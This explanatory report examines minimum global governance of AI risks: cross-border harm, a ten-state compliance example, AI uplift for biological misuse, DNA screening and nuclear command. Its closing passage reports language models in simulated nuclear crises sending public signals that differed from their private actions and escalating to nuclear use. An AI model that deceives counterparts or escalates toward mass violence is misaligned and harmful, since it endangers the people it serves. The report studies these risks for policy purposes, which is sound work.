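# Minimum global governance of AI risks to health, nuclear security and finance

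## What minimum global governance of AI means and when a risk calls for it

Minimum global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that every country should apply a small common set of rules to the most dangerous AI systems and otherwise stay free to regulate AI as it likes. Supporters, who include heads of government, former diplomats and AI researchers, argue that some harms from advanced AI would cross borders so easily that no government could protect its people through domestic laws alone. Opponents think global rules would hold back a useful technology. Some people who accept the danger doubt that rival powers could agree on rules or would follow them.

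In November 2026, after a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres appelle à la mise en place d'un cadre multilatéral* (2026). Days earlier, US President Donald Trump had rejected worldwide regulation of AI, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026).

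Most of the worry is about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, one that helps a chemist or a programmer may also help someone make a poison or hack a bank.

### Floors, uniform laws and regulators

Global governance covers every arrangement through which states, companies and international bodies manage a shared problem without a world government. Some of these arrangements are very loose, such as the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the UN opened in Geneva in July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes it as a meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power over any developer.

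In *Global Governance of AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, divides the subject into seven building blocks: red lines (practices that all states prohibit), safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutions. The institute drew up this list before the UN's scientific panel on AI had started work, and at the time it found no existing initiatives on emergency response or compliance.

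Rules between states are either binding or soft law. A binding rule is an obligation under international law, which a state usually accepts by ratifying a treaty. Soft law consists of agreed standards without legal force. These standards can still bind companies if a state writes them into its own statutes, but the state can later repeal those statutes without breaking an obligation to other states.

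Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States and China, deliberately works without binding rules. Its secretariat's executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, defended that approach for AI in June 2026. He said that APEC favours continuous, non-binding dialogue on good practice and that too much regulation could stifle the region's digital companies (CGTN, *APEC Secretariat executive director*, 2026).

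A common floor is a minimum set of rules that every country applies and may exceed. For example, the floor might require an independent evaluation of each frontier model before release, in which qualified people who do not work for the developer test the model's ability to help make biological weapons. A country could require only this evaluation, or it could add a licence, heavy liability for accidents or a ban on certain uses.

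Full harmonisation would go much further, since every country would have to adopt the same test, the same licence and perhaps the same fines, and a country with stricter rules might have to relax them. A world regulator would have its own authority over developers, and could block the release of a model even if the national government wanted to allow it. A floor requires neither. National agencies can apply it, and states can adopt it as a binding rule or as soft law. States may still want a small international body to collect reports or help them check on one another.

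A few other terms recur in proposals for such a floor. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or consultation between governments. Incident reporting is a duty or promise to tell other parties about serious AI failures and near misses. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It often focuses on compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train or run models, because a building full of chips is easier to find than software. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, make all these tasks harder because anyone can run or alter them and nobody can recall the copies.

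### The case as its advocates put it

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026 that the absence of global AI governance was "an enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop frameworks, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). He cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs and toxins), democracy and human dignity. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports the same four dangers.

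Carney proposed a more modest start, with ways to monitor AI and a practice of sharing lessons from AI incidents. Governments could begin both without a treaty, but it remains unclear who would organise the work. Carney had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before, and by the Canadian account they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, again with no coordinating body or timetable. The speech was also not mainly a warning. Xinhua's *"Openness, innovation, and cooperation" crucial to Asia-Pacific development, says Canadian PM* (2026) mentions AI only as one of the fields, along with supply chains, energy and food security, in which Asia-Pacific economies have deepened their cooperation.

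Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an article for *Time*, that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü is a Turkish diplomat who used to head the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

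The two precedents, bomb material and viruses, pose different problems. Bomb material is scarce and states guard it, while a virus copies itself and crosses borders on its own. AI resembles both. Training a frontier model takes scarce, expensive chips, but the finished model can be copied as easily as any other file. A rule that successfully controls the chips may therefore do nothing to stop a finished model from spreading.

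Robinson had set out a fuller list of dangers in a 2024 statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The list included nuclear risks, autonomous weapons, disinformation and the erosion of democracy. Robinson wanted "binding, globally agreed regulations" and thought the promises that companies and governments had just made at a summit in Seoul were too weak because they were voluntary. The underlying premise is that no country acting alone can tackle the biggest risks. It appears in an open letter that Robinson signed in February 2024 and that The Elders released with the Future of Life Institute.

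Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary, argued in a July essay for the think tank Chatham House, *Britain's place in the new world order*, that states must not wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before agreeing on rules (Cooper, 2026). States agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima had shown them what the weapon could do. As quoted in Bernama's *Uk's Cooper*, the essay contrasts the nuclear accords with AI, where global powers have no such agreements.

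In an interview quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, Cooper spoke mostly of dangers posed by people, including hybrid threats (hostile acts by states that stop short of open war), state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists. Cooper called for consensus among the leading AI nations on safety principles, which is closer to soft law than to Robinson's binding regulations. Cooper also held that countries would get the best out of AI only once they had enough agreement on guardrails, so the case for agreement rests on AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

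The history of nuclear weapons is a little less encouraging than Cooper suggests. The treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after Hiroshima, and by then five states had tested a bomb. A visible disaster may be neither necessary nor enough to produce agreement. A more immediate difficulty is that Cooper wants the United States and China to take part, yet the same essay advises Britain to expect less from Washington, as The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* points out.

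These lists overlap little, so people who agree that AI needs global governance can still disagree considerably about what to govern. Carney named biosecurity and the economy but left out nuclear weapons. Robinson's 2024 statement put nuclear risks first. Cooper was thinking of attackers. Each danger suggests different minimum rules. Fear of terrorists leads to rules on who may use a model and how well its developer guards it against theft, while fear for democracy leads to rules about political speech, on which the governments that would have to sign disagree much more.

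### Cross-border harm and the weakest link

The Future of Life Institute calls the harms of AI "transboundary", meaning that they do not stay within one jurisdiction. An engineered germ can spread across borders by itself, a criminal in one country can attack a hospital in another, and a failure in a shared system, such as a payment network or a shipping route, can reach everybody who depends on it.

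The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) describes a 2026 exercise on the last of these, in which about forty people from government, business and research played regional experts during a fictional AI-enabled disruption of shipping and trade. The first lesson they drew was that countries lack established channels for communicating with each other in such a crisis. Because the exercise was a role-play, it is evidence of how prepared countries are but not of how likely such a disruption is.

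Economists use the idea of public goods to define more exactly when one country's carelessness endangers every country. Public goods are benefits that reach people whether or not they helped to pay for them. In a 1983 paper, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, the American economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so extra height anywhere else adds no protection. Flood protection on this island is a weakest-link good, and flooding is a weakest-link risk, because the least careful citizen determines how safe everyone is.

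Scott Barrett applied the idea to international affairs in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox is the standard example. As long as the virus circulated in one country, it could return to all the others, so eradication depended on the last places to achieve it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Defence against an asteroid works the other way round, because one state that deflects it saves everybody, whatever the others do. Hirshleifer called such goods "best-shot".

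AI safety includes problems that one developer can solve for everyone and problems that require every developer to act. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to stop models from helping with weapons and publishes it, the whole world has the method without a treaty. Getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem, because a would-be poisoner whom nine models refuse can turn to a tenth that doesn't use it.

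The analogy with the dike is imperfect. The tenth model may be less capable than the other nine, and the poisoner still needs materials, skill and a place to work. If nine countries out of ten are careful, they probably gain some safety, whereas a single bad dike makes the other nine useless. Much of the argument for including *every* country depends on how closely a given AI danger resembles the dike case, which is a factual question.

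### A floor among ten states

A numerical example shows what a floor needs to last. Ten states consider a common set of AI safeguards. Each state that complies loses 20, and each gains 50 in safety only if all ten comply. The table shows how one state's result depends on what the others do. Its last row adds a competitive gain, which enters the example later.

| Choice of one state | All nine others comply | At least one other defects |
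|---|---|---|
| Comply | 30 | −20 |
| Defect, no competitive gain | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, competitive gain of 40 for a lone defector | 40 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a state does better to comply (30) than to defect (0) if the other nine comply, so the floor holds without any penalty once every state trusts the others to comply. But if every state expects the others to defect, they all defect and get 0, because a state that complied alone would lose 20. That outcome is also stable, so the ten states can remain stuck there even though all of them would prefer the floor.

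A state gains on average from complying when the chance that all nine others comply is above 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 50 equals the cost of 20. If the nine decide independently, the state has to be about 90 per cent sure of each one to be 40 per cent sure of all. Among the 193 members of the UN, the figure rises to 99.5 per cent. In this situation, Carney's two modest proposals, monitoring and shared lessons from incidents, could do a lot of good, because the states lack confidence in one another.

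If a state that defects alone also wins a competitive gain of 40, it does better than the 30 it would get by complying. Its companies skip the tests, release their models sooner and take customers from the nine states that comply. Those nine have each spent 20 for nothing, so they defect too, and every state ends up at 0. The example assumes that the competitive advantages cancel out when two or more states defect. A state now does better by defecting whatever it expects the others to do, so trust no longer helps.

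This floor needs enforcement. If inspectors caught every cheat, a penalty of more than 10 would be enough to deter cheating. If they catch only one in four, the penalty has to exceed 40. In theory, harsh punishment can therefore make up for weak verification, but few states would agree to harsh punishment based on doubtful evidence.

The result depends on the numbers, and their real values are disputed. With a competitive gain of 25, the floor would hold by trust alone. Even with a gain of 40, it would hold if governments believed that universal compliance was worth 500 to each of them, because complying would then bring a net benefit of 480. A government that puts the danger at only 10 will not comply unless compelled, since the burden of complying, 20, exceeds the benefit. So people who disagree about whether an AI agreement needs strong enforcement may be disagreeing about how bad the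 danger is. A common understanding of emerging risks, which Guterres also called for in Bridgetown according to Xinhua, might narrow that disagreement.

States also differ in what they can afford. Suppose safeguards cost the tenth state 60 because it has no testing laboratory or trained staff. It would lose 10 by joining, so it stays out, and each of the other nine loses the 30 it would have gained. If each of the nine gives the tenth state 2, it gains 8 by joining, and the minimum standard holds. In a weakest-link problem, states that help the weakest also protect themselves. The Future of Life Institute expects many countries without frontier developers to take part only if they get a share of AI's benefits.

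### Three questions to put to each risk

Whether a risk calls for global rules depends on how the harm travels and who can stop it, rather than on how large it is. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but a country can reduce deaths on its own roads by enforcing speed limits and seat belt use, without waiting for its neighbours. Radio interference kills hardly anyone, yet countries need common rules on frequencies because a transmitter in one country can drown out a station in another.

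Global rules also have drawbacks. They take years to negotiate and are hard to revise, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months, and a standard that every state will accept may be too weak to protect anyone. An agreement among a smaller group is sometimes enough. If only a handful of states can build a certain kind of model, and they can keep it from leaking, an agreement among them may be worth more than one among all 193 UN member states.

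Three questions help to identify which risks call for minimum global governance: whether the harm crosses borders, whether a state can protect itself alone, and whether outsiders could check compliance.

A harm that occurs in every country does not necessarily cross borders. An unfair hiring program may reject applicants in a hundred countries, but each country can ban it at home. Much of what Carney meant by human dignity may be of this kind. Biosecurity threats, by contrast, do cross borders. Threats to democracy fall in between, because a disinformation campaign may be foreign or domestic.

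The second question is whether a state can protect itself. It may be able to reduce a danger from abroad by repairing its software, stockpiling medicines or hardening its power grid, and the better these defences work, the weaker the case for a floor. Border controls, however, are little use against a file that anyone can download. Even where the harm would stay at home, a state may also be reluctant to adopt strict rules for fear that its companies would move to a laxer country. A floor would then protect each country's freedom to regulate carefully. This argument needs evidence that companies do move, though, and governments tend to overstate the risk when they want to avoid regulating.

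The third question is whether a rule is feasible. It is much easier to check whether a company has published a safety plan than whether a government has secretly trained a model for its own use. The Future of Life Institute notes that states may be reluctant to join an agreement without reliable ways to verify compliance that also protect their secrets. Where no such method exists, a binding rule may leave states that comply worse off than no rule, because only they would bear its burdens. Incident reporting and shared research might work better in that case, since they are useful even when some participants withhold information.

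## Health: biological misuse of AI and the limits of world health law

Among health risks, supporters of minimum global rules most fear an outbreak that someone starts with help from AI, deliberately or by accident. Turning a disease into a weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill. General-purpose AI models can supply some of the knowledge by gathering scattered information, explaining it to people with little training and suggesting why an experiment failed. Specialised models trained on biological data can propose new proteins or altered versions of known ones. Both kinds of model also speed up medical research, so banning them would lead to deaths too.

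AI could make accidents more likely. If it lets more people attempt difficult work with dangerous germs, some of them will have less training than the people who do it now. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Contagious diseases cross borders because people travel before they know they are ill. In February 2003 a doctor with SARS, then a new and unexplained lung disease, spent a night at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, warns in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* that an engineered germ could do as much damage as COVID-19, or much more.

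Poisons and germs that don't pass from person to person can kill without causing an epidemic. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, killed five people in the United States, but the disease didn't spread further. The case for global rules is therefore strongest for contagious diseases, although AI developers usually assess biological and chemical weapons together.

### What tests of AI models have found

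An international group of experts recently warned that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The evidence comes from written tests and from trials with people, and their results do not agree very well.

AI models excel on written tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94 per cent of experts at finding faults in virology procedures. Trials with people have had mixed results. Early trials found that AI gave little or no advantage over the internet alone, while a later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Most of the trials had small samples, and the models they tested soon went out of date. A realistic test of whether AI helps people build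 a weapon might also break the treaties against such weapons, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could search the web but not use AI tools. The 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours each, on tasks chosen to represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The staff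 who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent). Its members also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

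The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices, because so few people finished that it lost much of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with AI. Even if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers afterwards pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

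It is even harder to draw conclusions about the models of late 2026. The participants began with models from the first half of 2025 and had four hours of training in using them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The models often got genetic sequences wrong, a mistake that newer systems built for biology make less often. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together.

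The danger also depends on how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked the misuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). Much research of this sort also has peaceful uses, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon, but they suggest that trials with undergraduates miss some of the people who could misuse AI. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails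 against such use.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

For now, developers largely decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

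Anthropic has put all its most capable models of the second half of 2026 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but with varying confidence. In June it called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was still somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. Later that month, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 remained.

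The November judgement on Mythos 5.2 relied partly on an exercise in which people used the model for demanding research, including work on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 participants in the virus exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what result would have reached that threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

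A company can change its own threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' policies, records that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams that already had experts, and the new wording is about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet.

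A single high threshold may also be the wrong tool. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* observes that Anthropic already adds protections before a model reaches CB-2, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Such levels would suit an international agreement because governments could start consulting one another before anyone had to declare an emergency.

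Anthropic also decides how strict its safeguards are. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for the more permissive Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still barred virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for good or harm. The decision may well have been right, since excessive blocking holds up medical research. But people in every country where the model is available have a stake in it, and their governments had no formal part in making it.

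Other developers use different scales. OpenAI has a "High" capability level and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", so a government cannot easily tell whether two companies' models are equally dangerous. A common minimum standard would need a shared threshold and probably some independent evaluation. In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which capabilities need limits. They reason that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond.

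Company safeguards do little about models that anyone can download. Most specialised biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It cites a study that judged 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 tools.

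### What states have already agreed

States have made health law together since the nineteenth century, and most of it concerns what they do once an outbreak has begun. The main binding rules are the International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may be an international emergency, whatever caused it. It must also maintain the ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. If WHO hears of such an event from other sources, it can ask the government to confirm it. But WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent or punish a government that hides an outbreak.

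The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". They also require each country to have an authority to carry out the regulations, and they set up a committee to oversee them and a mechanism for finding money for poorer states. The amendments do not cover AI models or the control of dangerous research.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, covers prevention, research and the sharing of vaccines. Its hardest question is in an annex, under which countries that find a new germ would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside a fifth of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO to distribute in a pandemic. The Assembly adopted the agreement without this annex and set May 2026 as the target for finishing it. States cannot sign the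 agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement for it to enter into force.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, comes closest to covering the danger from AI. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It also obliges each state to prevent such activity on its own territory, which arguably covers a company whose AI model gives dangerous help, although the drafters did not foresee such models. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also requires every UN member to have laws that keep these weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

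The convention has a small support office in Geneva but no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

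| Instrument or body | States that have left or refused |
|---|---|
| WHO | The United States left in January 2026. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave. |
| 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations | The United States rejected them in July 2025. Italy and Israel announced rejections in the same month. |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | The United States left the negotiations. Eleven states abstained in the committee vote, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. |
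| Biological Weapons Convention | Israel has not signed, and Egypt signed but did not ratify. The United States is a party but rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. |

The American departure from WHO matters a great deal for AI because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies. A binding rule offers less security if a state can leave after a year's notice, as the United States did with WHO. American officials rejected the 2024 amendments as a threat to national sovereignty, and the United States stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement even though it explicitly denies WHO the power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or changes to national law.

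Binding health rules remain possible. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations entered into force in September 2025 without the United States, less than sixteen months after their adoption. They took effect quickly because, under an unusual procedure, amendments bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, binds only states that ratify it. Even on the planned timetable, nearly four and a half years would have passed between the Assembly's launch of the process in December 2021 and the first signature. An opt-out procedure therefore looks far better suited to technical updates to AI rules than a new round of ratification.

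The United States may accept rules on biological weapons that it would refuse from a health agency. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. The United States had rejected the 2001 protocol on the grounds that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Nobody has yet shown that AI can verify compliance, which is difficult because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

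### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A narrower rule could avoid many of these difficulties. Biologists often order DNA from commercial firms, which make it to the customer's sequence. Before shipping an order, a careful firm compares it with the sequences of dangerous germs and toxins and checks who the customer is. This screening makes it harder to get the physical material needed to act on harmful advice, whether the advice came from a company's chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

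Much of the gene synthesis industry already screens its orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, promise to screen, and the consortium has put their share of the world market at about 80 per cent. The promise is voluntary, and a firm that doesn't screen saves money and ships faster. This is close to a pure weakest-link risk, because a customer turned away by careful firms can look for a careless one abroad.

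National rules on DNA screening are patchy. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from firms that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Gounder says the weaknesses exposed by Anthropic's five cases include gaps in DNA screening.

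AI may also weaken screening. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening programs failed to recognise many of them. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the redesigned toxins, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. A rule requiring a particular screening program would soon be out of date, so it would be better to require a level of performance and test it regularly.

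A minimum rule could require every firm that sells synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, and require makers of equipment that produces DNA in a buyer's own laboratory to build screening into the machines. It could also give firms a confidential way to warn one another about orders they have refused. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because an inspector can place a test order and see whether the firm fills it, without entering a laboratory or reading an AI company's code.

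Screening would not stop everybody, because a government with its own laboratories does not need a commercial supplier and some dangerous germs exist in nature. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons.

### Clinical AI as a national matter

Medical AI used on patients also raises serious safety questions, but few of them require global rules. Utah, for example, allows an AI system to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which another system, from the company Nolla Health, can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the state's safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they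 are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the system makes a mistake, the likely victim is a patient in Utah, and the state can find the patient, examine the records and stop the pilot. Other places can learn from the results and decline to copy any rules that prove too loose. A global minimum would add little and might prevent the experiment. But an AI that prescribed antibiotics too freely could encourage resistant bacteria, which cross borders, and a fault in a system used by hospitals in fifty countries would be worth reporting to all fifty.

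### The three questions applied to health

The harm from a contagious outbreak clearly crosses borders, but how much AI adds to the likelihood of one is much less certain. A government that finds the Hong trial reassuring will value minimum global rules less than one that gives more weight to Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5. A DNA screening rule makes sense under either view, since screening is fairly cheap and would be useful even without AI.

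States can partly protect themselves by watching for new diseases, stockpiling medicines and improving the air in crowded buildings, all of which also helps against natural outbreaks. New Zealand kept deaths from COVID-19 very low for two years by closing its borders, but the closures caused serious hardship, and the virus spread widely once the borders reopened. Few countries could do the same, and it would be nearly impossible for one with long land borders.

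Whether outsiders could check compliance depends on the rule. They can test a DNA supplier by placing an order, and they can test a commercial AI model if its developer gives them access. They would have to test open-weight models before publication. Secret state weapons programmes are the hardest to check. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, has had no inspectors in half a century, and minimum rules for AI companies would not provide any.

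## Nuclear security: AI in weapons command and around nuclear facilities

AI raises two nuclear security problems that need different rules, though warnings often treat them as one. The first is that armed forces may use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, help a leader decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and transmit the order. This problem concerns only the nine nuclear-armed states, which are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, France, the United States, Russia and China) plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The second problem is that thieves, saboteurs and hackers may use AI against civil nuclear material and power plants, which exist in dozens of countries.

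### How AI could mislead a commander

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a chain of people and machines. Satellites and radars watch for launches, computers combine their readings, and officers judge whether an alarm is genuine. Advisers then set out the options, the leader decides, and coded orders go to the crews. AI is most likely to be used near the start of this chain, where sensors produce far more data than people can read.

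A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. Faster analysis by AI could leave more of that time for thought. It could also leave less, if commanders come to expect decisions as fast as the software works or if a nervous rival readies its own missiles to launch sooner.

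False alarms have happened without any AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles and gave the warning their highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov drew on knowledge that the warning system lacked. Software that learns from examples has a further handicap, because nobody has examples of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on.

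People also tend to accept an automated system's output, especially when it is usually right and they are short of time. Psychologists call this automation bias. In Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British jet and an American one after the software misclassified them as missiles.

Over-reliance can cancel out an improvement in the technology. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and its officers recognise 99 out of 100 false alarms. On average, they mistake one false alarm for a real attack every million days. New AI software then cuts false alarms to one day in 100,000, but after years of good service the officers trust it so much that they recognise only 80 out of 100. They now mistake two false alarms for real attacks every million days, twice as many as before, even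 though the software gives a tenth as many false alarms.

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists shortened response times, automation bias and false outputs among the dangers. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that former military officers and other experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems and lead to a hasty launch.

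Herzog and colleagues reproduce a set of principles that came out of a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. The first is that people must be able to review and override an AI system's output, even under severe time pressure. The second is that civilian and military authorities must be able to audit its data and logic. The third is that states should introduce new surveillance and command systems only if these have been shown to make nuclear use less likely. This last condition is sensible but very hard to meet, because false alarms are so rare that it could take decades of operation to prove that a new system had reduced them.

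AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside the chain of command. An adviser might ask a general-purpose model to summarise the intelligence or suggest a response, and a rule limited to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems would not cover that use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, therefore uses the broader term "nuclear-adjacent systems". It recommends independent review, logs of what the software did and tests of how people behave when they use it.

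### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, tested how three general-purpose models behave in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

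Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side affected by this accident knew about it.

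The table shows how often each model reached a given level of violence. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Tactical weapons are nuclear weapons for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes aim at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
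| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

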